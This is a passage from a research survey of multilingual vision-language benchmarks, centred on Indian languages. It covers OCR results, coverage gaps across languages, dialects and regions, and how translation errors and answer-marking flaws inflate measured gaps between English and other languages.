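| Santali | 80.3 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 27.4 |
| Kashmiri | 55.9 | 44.5 | 29.9 | −0.6 |

Sarvam Vision came first in all of the 22 languages except Odia, where it lost to Google's commercial text-recognition service, which scored 82.2. Sarvam AI chose the pages, trained its model on similar kinds of documents and ran the comparison itself, so its narrow lead over Gemini in Hindi or Telugu is weak evidence that its model is better. The 31-point lead in Maithili is stronger evidence, though someone else would need to confirm it on other pages.

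The differences between the general-purpose models are more informative, since Sarvam AI had no obvious reason to favour one over another. All three read Hindi well but differ greatly in Odia and Telugu. GPT-5.2's weakness matches GPT-4o's on IndicVisionBench, so OpenAI's models still seemed to have trouble with several Indian scripts in late 2025. GPT-5.2 scored −21.2 in Sanskrit. A negative score means more errors than words on the page, which happens when a model adds text that isn't there.

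An unfamiliar script can't explain every low score. Modern Maithili and Nepali both use the same script as Hindi, yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.6 in Nepali and only 51.0 in Maithili. Some of the Maithili pages may use the language's older script, which could explain part of the gap, but a model that is weak in a language will also guess badly where the print is unclear. Even Sarvam Vision makes this kind of mistake. It read the name on a Kolkata shop sign, probably "Diamond Library" in Bengali letters, as "Doyamondilibrerii".

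Much of Gemini's large apparent improvement since IndicVisionBench, where version 2.5 Flash got more than half of the words wrong in Malayalam, may come from the change of test. Gemma 3 27B was tested on both. Its word accuracy in Hindi was 41 on IndicVisionBench's pages (converted from an average word error rate of 0.59) and 85.6 on Sarvam AI's samples. In Telugu, it was about −5 and 53.9. Sarvam AI cuts its pages into blocks, which are easier to copy than whole pages, so its scores can't be used to measure progress since IndicVisionBench.

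## Which languages, regions and scripts are missing?

Sarvam AI's test includes all 22 of India's official languages, but it only measures how well a model copies text. It doesn't show whether a model can answer questions about a photograph in Maithili, for example. A benchmark's list of languages is of little use unless each language has enough items that test the relevant skill.

AyaVisionBench has nine tasks in 23 languages. *HinTel-AlignBench* lists it as having 135 questions per language. With an average of 15 questions per task, one more correct answer raises a task's score in that language by almost 7 percentage points. *MVL-SIB* (2025) covers 205 languages by its own count, but it has only 70 pictures and one kind of task, matching pictures to sentences on the same topic.

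| Benchmark | Languages | Countries | Items per language | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVL-SIB | 205 | None in particular | One task | 70, the same for all languages | Translated |
| ALM-Bench | About 100 | Many | About 230 | Mostly from the web | Machine-written, human-corrected |
| XM100 | 36 | Mixed | 100 captions | 100, the same for all languages | Native-written |
| CVQA | 31 | 30 | About 270 per country-language pair | Contributors' own or openly licensed | Native-written |
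| Kaleidoscope | 18 | Not sorted by country | From 126 (Nepali) to 2,000 (Portuguese) | Exam papers | Local exams |
| Afri-MCQA | 15 | 12 | 500 | Local writers' choice | Native-written |
| xGQA | 7, plus English | None in particular | 9,666 | Visual Genome | Translated |
| MaRVL | 5 | Not sorted by country | About 1,100 | Web search by native speakers | Native-written |
| DRISHTIKON | 14, plus English | India | 4,286 | Google Image Search | Machine-translated |
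| IndicVisionBench | 10, plus English | India | 822 (Punjabi) to 3,324 (Hindi) | Google search, volunteers' photographs | Translated, human-corrected |
| HinTel-AlignBench | 2, plus English | India, in part | About 4,000 | English tests, exams, Indian photographs | Mostly translated |
| BanglaVerse | 4, plus 5 dialects | Mainly Bangladesh | 2,303 questions, 1,152 captions | News, encyclopedias, books | Native Bangla, machine-translated into the rest |

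The benchmarks with the most questions in a language don't always cover its region best. xGQA has almost 9,700 questions in Bengali, but none are about Bengal. CVQA has only 286, which Bengali speakers wrote about local pictures. *HinTel-AlignBench* has 3,902 questions in Hindi, of which 945 are about photographs from Hindi-speaking regions and the rest are entrance-exam problems and translations of English tests.

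### India's 22 official languages

A schedule to the Indian constitution lists 22 official languages, known as the "scheduled languages". IndicVisionBench covers ten of them: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. DRISHTIKON adds Assamese, Konkani, Sindhi and Urdu. The other eight are in neither benchmark.

| Language | Speakers in India, 2011 | Usual script |
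|---|---|---|
| Maithili | 13.6 million | Devanagari (as for Hindi) |
| Santali | 7.4 million | Ol Chiki |
| Kashmiri | 6.8 million | Perso-Arabic |
| Nepali | 2.9 million | Devanagari |
| Dogri | 2.6 million | Devanagari |
| Manipuri | Under 2.6 million | Meitei Mayek or Bengali |
| Bodo | Under 2.6 million | Devanagari |
| Sanskrit | 24,821 | Devanagari |

These are census figures for mother tongues. Most come from a list the Home Ministry gave to the Lok Sabha (2021), the lower house of parliament, and the Sanskrit figure comes from BloombergQuint's *Hindi Added 10 Crore Speakers In A Decade*.

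Other benchmarks fill a few of the gaps. Sarvam AI's text samples cover all eight languages, and Kaleidoscope has some exam questions in Nepali. MVL-SIB and ALM-Bench are broad enough that they probably include several of the eight. *BhashaSutra* (Kumar, Raj and Saha, 2026) surveys more than 200 datasets for Indian languages. Its section on question answering lists visual datasets for Odia and Assamese but none for these eight languages. Maithili, Kashmiri and Sanskrit do have text-only datasets, so a general lack of research on these languages doesn't fully explain the lack of visual ones.

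IndicVisionBench covers only 10 of India's 22 scheduled languages, but those ten are the mother tongues of about 88% of Indians. DRISHTIKON's 14 cover about 94%. The largest language missing from IndicVisionBench is Urdu, which has 50.8 million speakers in India, more than Kannada, Odia, Malayalam or Punjabi. DRISHTIKON includes Sindhi but not Maithili, which has almost five times as many speakers in India.

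The figure for Hindi also includes people who named other mother tongues. The census's *Abstract of Speakers' Strength of Languages and Mother Tongues* groups 270 mother tongues under 121 languages. Hindi's 528 million speakers include 16.2 million people who named Chhattisgarhi as their mother tongue (more than the number who named Maithili) and 2.5 million who named Garhwali. Both groups count as covered in the 88%, but a test in standard Hindi may be a poor measure of how well a model understands Chhattisgarhi or Garhwali.

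A benchmark can also cover a region without covering its language. IndicVisionBench has 100 pictures from Manipur and 105 from Jammu and Kashmir, but no questions in Manipuri or Kashmiri. Maji and colleagues mention Manipuri dance costume as something that earlier benchmarks miss, but the 15 languages in their own benchmark, DRISHTIKON, do not include Manipuri.

### Dialects

Most benchmarks use only the standard written form of a language. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* introduces BanglaVerse, a dataset that tests how much this matters for Bangla (Bengali). Its five creators, all native speakers, wrote captions and four-option questions in standard Bangla for 1,152 pictures of subjects such as food, history, films and politics. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the text into English, Hindi and Urdu. A small Qwen model, which the researchers had trained on an existing collection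 of dialect sentences, rewrote the text in the dialects of Barishal, Chittagong, Noakhali, Rangpur and Sylhet.

The table shows each model's score in standard Bangla and how much its average score across the five dialects differs on the same pictures. An LLM judge graded the captions, and the scores are shown here out of 100.

| Model | Questions, standard Bangla | Change in dialects | Captions, standard Bangla | Change in dialects |
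|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.8% | −1.7 | 53.9 | −10.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.2% | −2.3 | 56.2 | −14.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0% | −2.9 | 53.8 | −12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.1% | −1.9 | 46.1 | −7.1 |

The models did nearly as well on dialect questions as on standard ones, but much worse when they had to write captions in dialect. Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, however, scored about 1 point higher in dialect than in the standard language, though they were poor in both.

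The drop in caption scores is less certain than its size suggests. Two experts compared the judge model's grades with their own, but only for captions in standard Bangla. If the judge handles Sylheti poorly, it may give good Sylheti captions low grades. A second judge model ranked the captions in broadly the same way, but it could have the same weakness.

The small drop in scores on the dialect questions may understate the effect of dialect. The sentences seem mostly correct. One native speaker of each dialect checked 90 machine-written items, and reviewers gave full marks to 92.6% of all the items they checked, including the translations. But the sentences began as standard Bangla, and a person from Sylhet asking about a fishing trap might use a local word that rewriting a standard question would not produce. Questions that dialect speakers wrote would be a harder and more realistic test.

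Subject affected accuracy far more than dialect did. Averaged over all the models and language varieties, accuracy without worked examples in the prompt was 76.6% for food and 33.6% for media and films. Some of that 43-point gap may reflect harder questions, but a model that doesn't recognise a Bangladeshi actor will fail in any dialect. Switching from standard Bangla to Urdu also lowered the models' average accuracy from 57.4% to 50.1%, a larger drop than switching to a dialect caused.

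BanglaVerse leaves out many varieties of Bengali. Its five dialects are all from Bangladesh, with none from West Bengal, Tripura or Assam's Barak Valley, although India has 97 million Bengali speakers.

### Speech and mixed language

Text benchmarks largely leave out people who rarely write their language or who write it in a non-standard way. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses speech instead, with 5,050 released recordings in which 1,062 people from 102 Indian districts describe pictures in Hindi. The project took new photographs for this purpose, many specific to a district, and asked people to say whatever came to mind in the language they speak at home. The speakers are aged 20 to 70, and almost exactly half are women.

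Vaani tests whether software can transcribe what a person said and find the picture the person was describing. It has no questions about the pictures, so it isn't a VQA benchmark.

Three people, usually from the speaker's own district, transcribed each recording. Even ignoring punctuation, their versions differed for 75.5% of the recordings, because Hindi words often have several acceptable spellings or forms. Pulikodan and colleagues tested ten speech-recognition systems against these transcripts. The average word error rate was 24.8% with a single transcript but 17.8% when a word could match any of the three, so more than a quarter of the apparent errors were legitimate variants. To check that this rule wasn't too lenient, the researchers listened to 242 recordings and found that the combined transcripts were correct for all but one.

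Finding the right picture was much harder. One model that accepts both text and speech picked the right picture out of 3,701 for 7.3% of the typed descriptions but only 1.5% of the spoken ones. Random guessing would succeed 0.03% of the time. Background noise doesn't seem to explain the gap, because clean computer-generated speech raised the score only to 1.7%. The descriptions last about eight seconds on average and may fit several pictures, so even a model that understood every word could miss some. The models tested are also search models, which match descriptions to pictures and may be weaker than the best VLMs. On Afri-MCQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well with spoken questions as with typed ones.

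The recordings also contain English words, as everyday Hindi does. All the speech-recognition systems had higher error rates on these words than on the Hindi ones, but the size of the gap varied widely. Google's Chirp 3 got 10.2% of the Hindi words and 12.8% of the English words wrong, while Shrutam, an open Hindi system, got 12.8% and 28.3% wrong.

People also mix English into Hindi when they type. Someone in Delhi might ask about a photograph, "Is dish ka naam kya hai?" ("What is the name of this dish?"), using an English noun with Hindi grammar in Roman letters. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025) provides 376,000 annotated examples of such text in Roman and Devanagari script, but no pictures. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025), a survey of research on mixed language, describes work with images as limited and cites only one VQA study, from 2021. A model's score on formal Hindi in Devanagari is therefore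 weak evidence of how well it handles mixed questions typed in Roman letters.

### Countries, villages and everyday scenes

CVQA has 39 country-language pairs for 30 countries, so at least 21 of the countries are represented by only one language. For those countries, the benchmark tests a model's knowledge only through the language that the organisers found writers for. Bagheri Nezhad describes a review of 105 benchmarks for cultural alignment that found the same bias. Most concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and whole nations, and include little on minorities or differences within a country.

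Coverage of rural areas is hard to assess because the benchmarks rarely label them. IndicVisionBench and DRISHTIKON record the state each picture represents, but not whether it shows a city or a village. Vaani's data, collected by district, is more promising, though Pulikodan and colleagues don't compare results for urban and rural speakers.

The way benchmark builders select pictures also excludes everyday scenes. Faraz and colleagues told their image collectors to reject any picture not clearly tied to a culture or an Indian state. This rule makes sense for a test organised by state, but it excludes kitchens, bus stops and repair shops that could be almost anywhere in the country. A model must be able to interpret such scenes to help someone who photographs a broken water pump and asks what is wrong with it.

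Another gap is in testing whether models can read text in pictures. CVQA's annotators blurred any words that gave away an answer, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would use a shop sign as a clue. MTVQA does test reading in pictures, with 28,600 questions in nine languages, but none is Indian. IndicVisionBench covers Indian languages, but its text track uses book pages. Singh (2026), in *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, tested ten systems on printed Hindi and found that good English text recognition did not predict good results, so English tests can't replace the missing ones. GPT-5.5 scored 58.5 out of 100 on a measure of matching letters and words, the same as EasyOCR, a much simpler program, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.3.

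All the benchmarks in the first table use still pictures. A photograph can show a dancer's costume but not the steps, or two people bowing but not who bowed first. Bagheri Nezhad points to recent video benchmarks that require a model to combine gestures, speech and the order of events, but these are separate from the main multilingual suites.

### Why the same languages go missing

The languages and dialects a benchmark covers depend on which speakers its builders can reach. BanglaVerse has five dialects, and the researchers found one student speaker of each to check the text. Vaani reached 102 districts because it paid local organisations to find speakers and hired transcribers from the same areas, which few university teams can afford.

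Image licences also limit coverage. Faraz and colleagues accepted web images only if their licences allowed commercial use. They aimed for about 100 pictures per place but fell short in several, finding only 75 for Meghalaya, 78 for Mizoram and 54 for Dadra and Nagar Haveli and Daman and Diu. Places that few people photograph and share under open licences will have fewer pictures in any benchmark built this way. New photographs, such as Vaani's, avoid this problem but cost more.

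Translation makes adding a language much faster, but only where the translations are good. *HinTel-AlignBench* compared four translation systems on 50 samples and chose the best for each language. Reviewers accepted 79% of the translations in one of its sets unchanged, and the paper estimates that most items took a fifth of the time needed to write new ones. Kumar and colleagues list translation data for all 22 of India's scheduled languages, so translation software for Bodo or Dogri is possible. But if that software makes more mistakes, reviewers must rewrite more of the text, and a team without a Bodo speaker can't check the Bodo translations at all.

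Existing models also influence which languages benchmarks cover. *HinTel-AlignBench* includes only models whose developers say they support the language being tested, and the researchers found very few for Telugu, which has 81 million speakers. IndicVisionBench's ten Indian languages are exactly those that Krutrim's own model, Chitrarth, supports. Krutrim's training collection, *Chitrakshara* (Khan, Faraz and colleagues, 2026), contains 193 million images with text from the web, but covers only 11 Indian languages. A language with little text online is less likely to get a model, and companies have little reason to test a language that their models don't support. Without a benchmark, the lack of a working model is harder to notice, which helps the gap persist.

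### Broad but thin coverage

One response is to cover as many languages as possible, even with a very simple test. *Chitrarth* (2025) defends translating established English benchmarks for this reason. Translation supplies test items where none exist, keeps the original's quality control and gives every language the same questions.

*MVL-SIB* provides better evidence across a broad range of languages. The VLMs it tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did no better than chance at matching topics in N'Ko, a written standard for several West African languages. Performance in low-resource languages also fell more sharply when the task involved pictures than when it used only text. A developer who looked only at text scores would have overestimated how well these models handled pictures in those languages, and no in-depth cultural benchmark was available to correct the mistake.

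*MVL-SIB* also reports that its scores correlate with scores on other multilingual benchmarks, and concludes that it is a good general measure of multilingual visual understanding. But this correlation is untested for the roughly 100 languages that only *MVL-SIB* covers, because there are no other benchmark scores to compare.

The main argument against thin coverage is that a good result shows little. A model can match a sentence about sport to a picture of a football without knowing anything about the people who speak the language. Covering many countries has the same problem. GIMMICK, a benchmark that Maji and colleagues cite, has 728 cultural topics from 144 countries, or about five per country, which is too few to test knowledge of any one country well. Bagheri Nezhad also warns that local detail tends to disappear as collections of cultural data grow.

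A small, simple test is therefore much better at exposing failure than at confirming success. Seventy pictures may be enough to show that a model can't match topics in Santali, and a model that can't do that won't be able to discuss a Santali wedding. If a model passes, Santali speakers still have to write questions about the wedding to test whether it can discuss one.

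## How much of a measured language gap comes from the translation?

Most multilingual benchmarks are translations, and developers still build new ones this way. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) used language models to translate five English vision tests into French, German, Italian and Spanish. Suppose a model scores 70% on an English test and 60% on its Tamil translation. The 10-point gap may come from the model's poor Tamil, translation errors, or a scoring program that can't process Tamil replies. The share caused by translation varies greatly between tests.

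A translation error changes what the question means, so the answer key may no longer be correct. A translation artefact is a feature of translated text that changes a model's answer even when the translation preserves the meaning.

### How a translation changes a question

The Hindi and Tamil examples below come from *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, the audit of six Indian languages. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) found the Ukrainian examples in existing translations of text-only tests. The last two rows are simple illustrations.

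| Problem | Example | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | In Hindi, "What is the mean of the numbers?" became "What is the meaning of the numbers?" | Lower |
| Lost numbers | In a Tamil physics question, a resistance of 10⁻² ohm became 10 ohm, and "0.4 tesla" disappeared | Lower |
| Lost notation | In Hindi, the label KL became "ke. el.", but the figure still shows KL | Lower |
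| Grammatical gender | A Ukrainian verb ending fits only one of the two options | Higher or lower |
| Unnatural wording | In Ukrainian, a girl who clears a high-jump bar "passes through the crossbar" | Usually lower |
| English text in the picture | A Telugu question refers to a chart with English axis titles | Higher or lower |
| English-source cues | A Chinese question keeps the sentence structure of its English original | Possibly higher |

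The gender problem comes from Winogrande, a test in which the model must work out what a blank refers to. In one question, people worry that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, but "the ___ was not ruined." The English "was" fits both nouns. In Ukrainian, the verb agrees with its subject, and the translation used the neuter form. "Bed" is neuter and "blanket" is feminine, so the verb reveals that the answer is "bed." A feminine verb would have pointed to the wrong option. Yukhymenko and colleagues solved this by printing all the possible verb endings in the question.

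They trace many such flaws to software that translates the question and the answer options separately. The same flaws can occur in a visual multiple-choice test, where a model could pick the right option from its grammar without recognising anything in the picture.

### English to German and back

One way to isolate the effect of translation is to keep the test in English. Park and colleagues (2024) did this with xGQA in *Translation Deserves Better*. They used NLLB, an open translation system, to translate the English test questions into German and back, and kept the pictures and answers the same.

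They trained 12 VLMs on questions from GQA, xGQA's English source, and a second version of each model on GQA questions translated into German and back in the same way. The table shows average accuracy in their tests. For the last column, Google's software translated xGQA's questions from seven other languages into English, a common way to use an English-only model.

| Training questions | Original English test | Round-trip English test | Seven languages, translated into English |
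|---|---|---|---|
| Original GQA | 56.9% | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| Round-trip GQA | 55.1% | 52.8% | 53.1% |

Round-trip translation alone lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, more than the 5.1 points the models lost on the questions from the other seven languages. Translation by itself can therefore produce a gap as large as the one researchers would normally attribute to the language. Training on round-trip text recovered 2.4 of the 6.5 points but lowered accuracy on the original English questions by 1.8 points.

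Translation errors explain only part of the loss. Two Korean speakers examined 200 translated questions that one model had answered correctly only after training on round-trip text. More than 60% had no serious translation error, and most of those were paraphrases of the English. Translation errors are probably more common among all failures than in this sample, because both versions of the model would usually answer a badly garbled question incorrectly, which would exclude it from the sample.

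Park and colleagues also trained a classifier that told original English from round-trip English with 87% accuracy. They used it to sort the translated questions by whether they read like machine output or human writing. Training on round-trip text raised one model's accuracy by 3.4 points on the machine-like questions but only 0.3 points on the human-like ones. The gain therefore came mostly from the model getting used to the style of translated text.

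These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023 or earlier and had been trained on GQA's template questions, so even a good paraphrase could look unfamiliar. Newer models seem to cope better. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) translated text-only English questions into Chinese and back, and three OpenAI models lost an average of 2.2 points. However, the researchers had first removed the worst back-translations, which made the test easier.

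### 980 science questions in six Indian languages

*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, by Swastik R, examines a gap on a visual test in much more detail. The test has 980 English questions, each with a picture. Of these, 400 come from MathVista, a test of mathematics with figures; 400 from ScienceQA, a school science test; and 180 from the science and engineering questions in MMMU. The open system IndicTrans2 translated the questions and answer options into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, and nobody corrected the output. The pictures were left unchanged.

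The eight models date from 2024 and 2025. The fourth column of scores leaves out MathVista, where a marking flaw distorts some results, and is calculated from the published drops on the other two tests. The last two columns show how often the marking program found no usable answer in a reply and counted it as wrong.

| Model | English | Mean of six Indian languages | Drop | Drop without MathVista | No usable answer, English | No usable answer, Indian languages |
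|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.8% | 42.0% | 9.8 | −0.2 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 43.2% | 11.3 | 7.1 | 6% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.4% | 40.5% | 14.9 | 14.6 | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.3% | 34.8% | 15.5 | 19.2 | 21% | 18% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.6% | 25.2% | 20.4 | 28.9 | 16% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.3% | 30.5% | 20.8 | 21.1 | 7% | 20% |
| Aya Vision 8B | 42.0% | 20.2% | 21.9 | 30.5 | 9% | 38% |
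| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.9% | 40.0% | 24.9 | 21.9 | 3% | 14% |

Every model did worse in every Indian language than in English, with drops ranging from 9.8 to 24.9 points. The language itself doesn't account for all of the drop.

To check the translations, Swastik R had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash independently translate 50 questions into each language. A language model then compared the Gemini and IndicTrans2 versions with the English. It flagged a major error or omission in 19% of the 300 IndicTrans2 translations, but no native speaker has confirmed these judgments. The most common omission was the last sentence, which often contained the question. One Tamil item, for example, gives a ratio but leaves out the question about the length of the line.

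The estimated error rate was 47% for MMMU, 23% for MathVista and 5% for ScienceQA. Automatic checks for lost numbers, symbols and options found further problems. For example, the software was supposed to leave units of measurement untranslated, but it treated the final "s" of "Yes" as a unit. This garbled the "Yes" option in all 77 yes-or-no questions, and one Hindi version reads "you s".

If every major translation error turned a correct answer into a wrong one, GPT-4o would lose roughly 19% of its correct answers, or about 10 points of its 11.3-point drop. The same rough calculation gives about 12 points for Qwen3-VL-30B, half of its drop. The true effects must be smaller, because a model can sometimes answer a garbled question by luck or with help from the picture and options.

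Translation errors can explain even less of the gap on ScienceQA, where 389 of the 400 questions passed every automatic check in all six languages. Qwen3-VL-30B still lost 21.5 points there, though unusable replies may explain some of that loss.

**Unusable replies.** For multiple-choice questions, the marking program recognises only a Latin letter from A to D, so it misses correct answers given in words or as an option letter in Telugu script. Aya Vision's failure rate was 9% in English, 22% across Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and 54% across Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Of these six Indian languages, Aya's developers say it supports only Hindi.

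If only usable answers count, Aya's overall drop shrinks from 21.9 points to about 14, and Qwen3-VL-30B's from 24.9 to about 21. GPT-4o's stays at about 11. These estimates are imperfect too, because the remaining questions may be easier than average, but they show that the same marking rule can lower one model's score far more than another's.

The program also causes problems in English. Qwen2.5-VL-32B correctly answered 63.9% of the English multiple-choice questions but only 2.8% of the English questions that required a number. It tended to write long explanations that didn't end with a clear number. This lowered its English score and made its language gap look smaller.

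For 114 MathVista questions, the answer key contains the text of the correct option, such as "6cm", instead of its letter. Translation often changed that text, sometimes only by adding a space. So for the five models run through online services, the marking program could award credit on all 114 questions in English but on only 24 or 25 in each Indian language. This marking flaw could add as much as 9.2 points to a model's drop from English.

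Gemma 3 27B ran through an online service. Its score fell 24.3 points on MathVista and 5.4 on MMMU, but rose 2.7 on ScienceQA. Without MathVista, it has no overall gap, so the low end of the published range, 9.8 points, may be mostly a marking error. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL-30B also ran through online services, but their drops remain large on MMMU and ScienceQA.

All these problems lower scores in the Indian languages without showing that a model understands those languages poorly, so Swastik R treats each drop as an upper bound on the effect of the language itself.

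The bound is less certain because 43.2% of the pictures contain English text, mostly short labels. In 29.7% of the items, a word from the English question also appears as a label in the picture. A model with weak Tamil might use the English labels to guess what the question is about, which would hide part of its weakness. Or it might fail to connect a Tamil word with its English label, which would make the gap look larger. Translating the labels as well would show which effect is stronger.

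### Tests without the picture or with written reasoning

Swastik R also ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the pictures. Its English accuracy fell by 15.5 points, from 51.3% to 35.8%, but its accuracy in the Indian languages fell by only 4.9 to 9.7 points. This might suggest that the model uses the picture less when it handles the text poorly.

A simpler explanation is probably that the model often declined to answer in English without the picture. In that condition, 26% of the English replies contained a phrase such as "I don't" or "cannot", and the share with no usable answer rose from 7% to 25%. When only usable answers count, removing the picture lowered the score by 7.3 points in English and by between 3.8 and 11.2 points in the Indian languages. These drops show no clear difference between English and the Indian languages in how much the model used the picture.

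In another test, the prompt told the same model to think step by step. English accuracy barely changed, but accuracy fell by 14.4 points in Bengali, 11.4 in Kannada and 9.2 in Hindi. In those three languages, the share of replies without a usable answer also rose by 13 to 17 points. Marathi and Tamil had fewer unusable replies, and accuracy rose slightly in both. Longer replies gave the marking program more chances to miss the answer, so much of the apparent loss in reasoning may be due to formatting. But accuracy still fell in five of the six languages when only usable answers counted, so formatting probably isn't the whole explanation.

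### What a translation error costs

Studies of text-only models give better estimates of how much a translation error lowers scores because they cover more languages and often use better translations. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines English tests that the translation service DeepL translated into 20 European languages. In a French item on ethics, "Wrong" became "Faux", which means factually false. In a Slovenian mathematics problem, feet became metres, so the calculation no longer worked.

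Language models marked the errors in 651 translations, and these errors were compared with the answers of eight models. The statistical analysis accounts for the language, the test, the model answering, whether that model had answered the English original correctly, and flaws already present in the English.

A translation with at least one error lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 to 8 points, depending on which model marked the errors. On questions the tested model had answered correctly in English, the loss was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in 63% of the translations, so errors lowered the overall score by about 4.3 points.

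The errors are associated with the losses but may not have caused them, because questions that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer for other reasons. The error counts are also uncertain. Thellmann and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in a separate sample, and GPT-5.2, which matched them best, scored only 0.55 out of 1.

Translation errors hardly affected the ranking of the models. When the researchers estimated how each model would have scored without them, scores rose by about 1 to 4.6 points, but the order stayed almost the same. This makes sense because every model gets the same flawed questions. Unusable replies could affect the ranking more, because their share varied by model, from 6% to 38% in the Indian-language audit. A translated test may therefore rank models fairly well even if its scores are too low, as long as the marking program can read all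 the models' answers.

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found a consistent language gap on MGSM, the set of school mathematics problems that PangeaBench also uses. The gap appeared even in languages with plenty of training data, such as German and French. Most of it disappeared after they corrected translation errors and standardised how the software extracts answers.

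Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated four English tests into up to eight eastern and southern European languages. They generated several translations, then had a language model rank or combine them. Average scores across four small and medium-sized models rose by 0.9 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 3.4 on Winogrande.

A higher score doesn't prove that a translation is better, because models also score higher when a question gives away its answer. For example, Gemma 3 12B scored 3.9 points lower on the new Ukrainian translation of Winogrande, perhaps because verb endings no longer helped reveal the answers. In Bulgarian, all four models did better on an older Winogrande translation by professionals than on the new automatic one.

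For these European languages, poor translation seems to lower scores by roughly 1 to 5 points. The loss may be larger where translation software is weaker or the questions are more technical, as in the Indian-language audit. Poor translation may also account for part of DRISHTIKON's large gaps in Konkani and Sindhi.

### English cues in translated questions

A translation can also make a question easier by keeping English sentence patterns or references that a model has learned from English text. Some researchers call the resulting increase in scores a "translation tax" and suggest that it affects all translated tests. If the increase were constant, they could subtract it from the scores.

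Lin and colleagues looked for such a constant in a Chinese translation of MMLU, using four methods.

The first was the round trip through Chinese described above. The average loss was 2.2 points, with a margin of error almost as large as the loss itself. Without the model whose answers were hardest to extract, the loss was 1.5 points and could easily have been due to chance.

They then had a language model rate a small sample of questions for English cues. The ratings didn't predict which questions the models would get wrong after the round trip. But only one of the 26 questions with complete ratings showed any effect, so this test was unlikely to find a pattern.

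The third method compared the translated questions with Chinese exam questions. OpenAI's models scored about the same on both. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek's chat model and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on the translations, while a third, GLM-4.5, scored 4 points higher. The two tests contain different questions, so the lower scores may come from the models' familiarity with Chinese exam content rather than from the translation.

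Finally, they had a language model rewrite 120 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content. Scores rose by 10.3 points on the questions that translation seemed to have harmed most and fell by 1.5 points on those it seemed to have harmed least. If English cues had been helping, removing them should have lowered scores.

However, the way Lin and colleagues chose the questions could produce much of this pattern. The first group contained questions that all three OpenAI models had answered correctly in English but at least one had missed in Chinese. Scores on such questions are likely to improve after almost any rewording. The same three models had answered every question in the second group correctly in both languages, so their scores on it could only fall. When Lin and colleagues kept only the rewrites that two human reviewers had approved, the overall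 gain was 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

The four results don't support a single correction. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every translated score would make some scores less accurate.

### The case for parallel items

Translating a test gives each language the same items, so a gap between English and Telugu can't come from a harder picture or task. *HinTel-AlignBench* defends translated tests for this reason, and its design also allows a comparison with Indian material.

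Three of its sets are translations of English tests. VQAv2 has general questions about photographs, RealWorldQA tests spatial understanding, and CLEVR-Math covers simple arithmetic about pictured objects. Each translation had only one reviewer, a fluent speaker. The team decided against back-translation for choosing which items to review, because it skewed the selection towards mistakes the translation software had made with high confidence. The same risk applies to xMMMU.

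The other two sets are Indian. JEE consists of questions with pictures from engineering college entrance exams, which the examiners publish in English and Indian languages. VAANI uses the Vaani project's photographs from Hindi- and Telugu-speaking regions. GPT-4.1 turned local speakers' descriptions of the photographs into multiple-choice questions in the local language and English, so the questions are based on local material but weren't written by native speakers.

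The scores below are the published averages over nine models for Hindi and five for Telugu. A positive gap means the models did better in English.

| Set | English, nine models | Hindi | Gap | English, five models | Telugu | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 66.3% | 53.7% | 12.5 | 74.6% | 71.1% | 3.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.5% | 54.0% | 8.5 | 67.6% | 59.4% | 8.2 |
| CLEVR-Math | 58.6% | 43.0% | 15.6 | 58.8% | 49.6% | 9.1 |
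| JEE | 22.3% | 20.0% | 2.3 | 41.2% | 34.9% | 6.3 |
| VAANI | 83.8% | 85.9% | −2.1 | 81.0% | 80.5% | 0.5 |

The gaps are largest on the tests translated from English and almost disappear on the Indian photographs. Translation is one possible explanation, but the individual results suggest others too.

On CLEVR-Math, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 98.8% in English and 29.1% in Hindi. No other model scored above 72% in English. Qwen was probably trained on CLEVR-Math or something very similar in English. The other eight models scored on average only about 10 points lower in Hindi than in English. A well-known English test can therefore exaggerate a language gap even when the translation is perfect, because models may have been trained on the original.

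Training can also shrink the gap. Chitrarth, which was trained on VQAv2 in several languages, lost only 2.5 points in Telugu on that test.

In VAANI, the wrong options that GPT-4.1 wrote are often weak, so a model may find the answer by elimination. Some of the English versions also fail to capture the full meaning of the options. Others ask the model to read an Indian-language sign in the photograph but translate the options into English, so none of them matches the sign. Translation often harms the English version of VAANI, which may be why the models did slightly better in Hindi.

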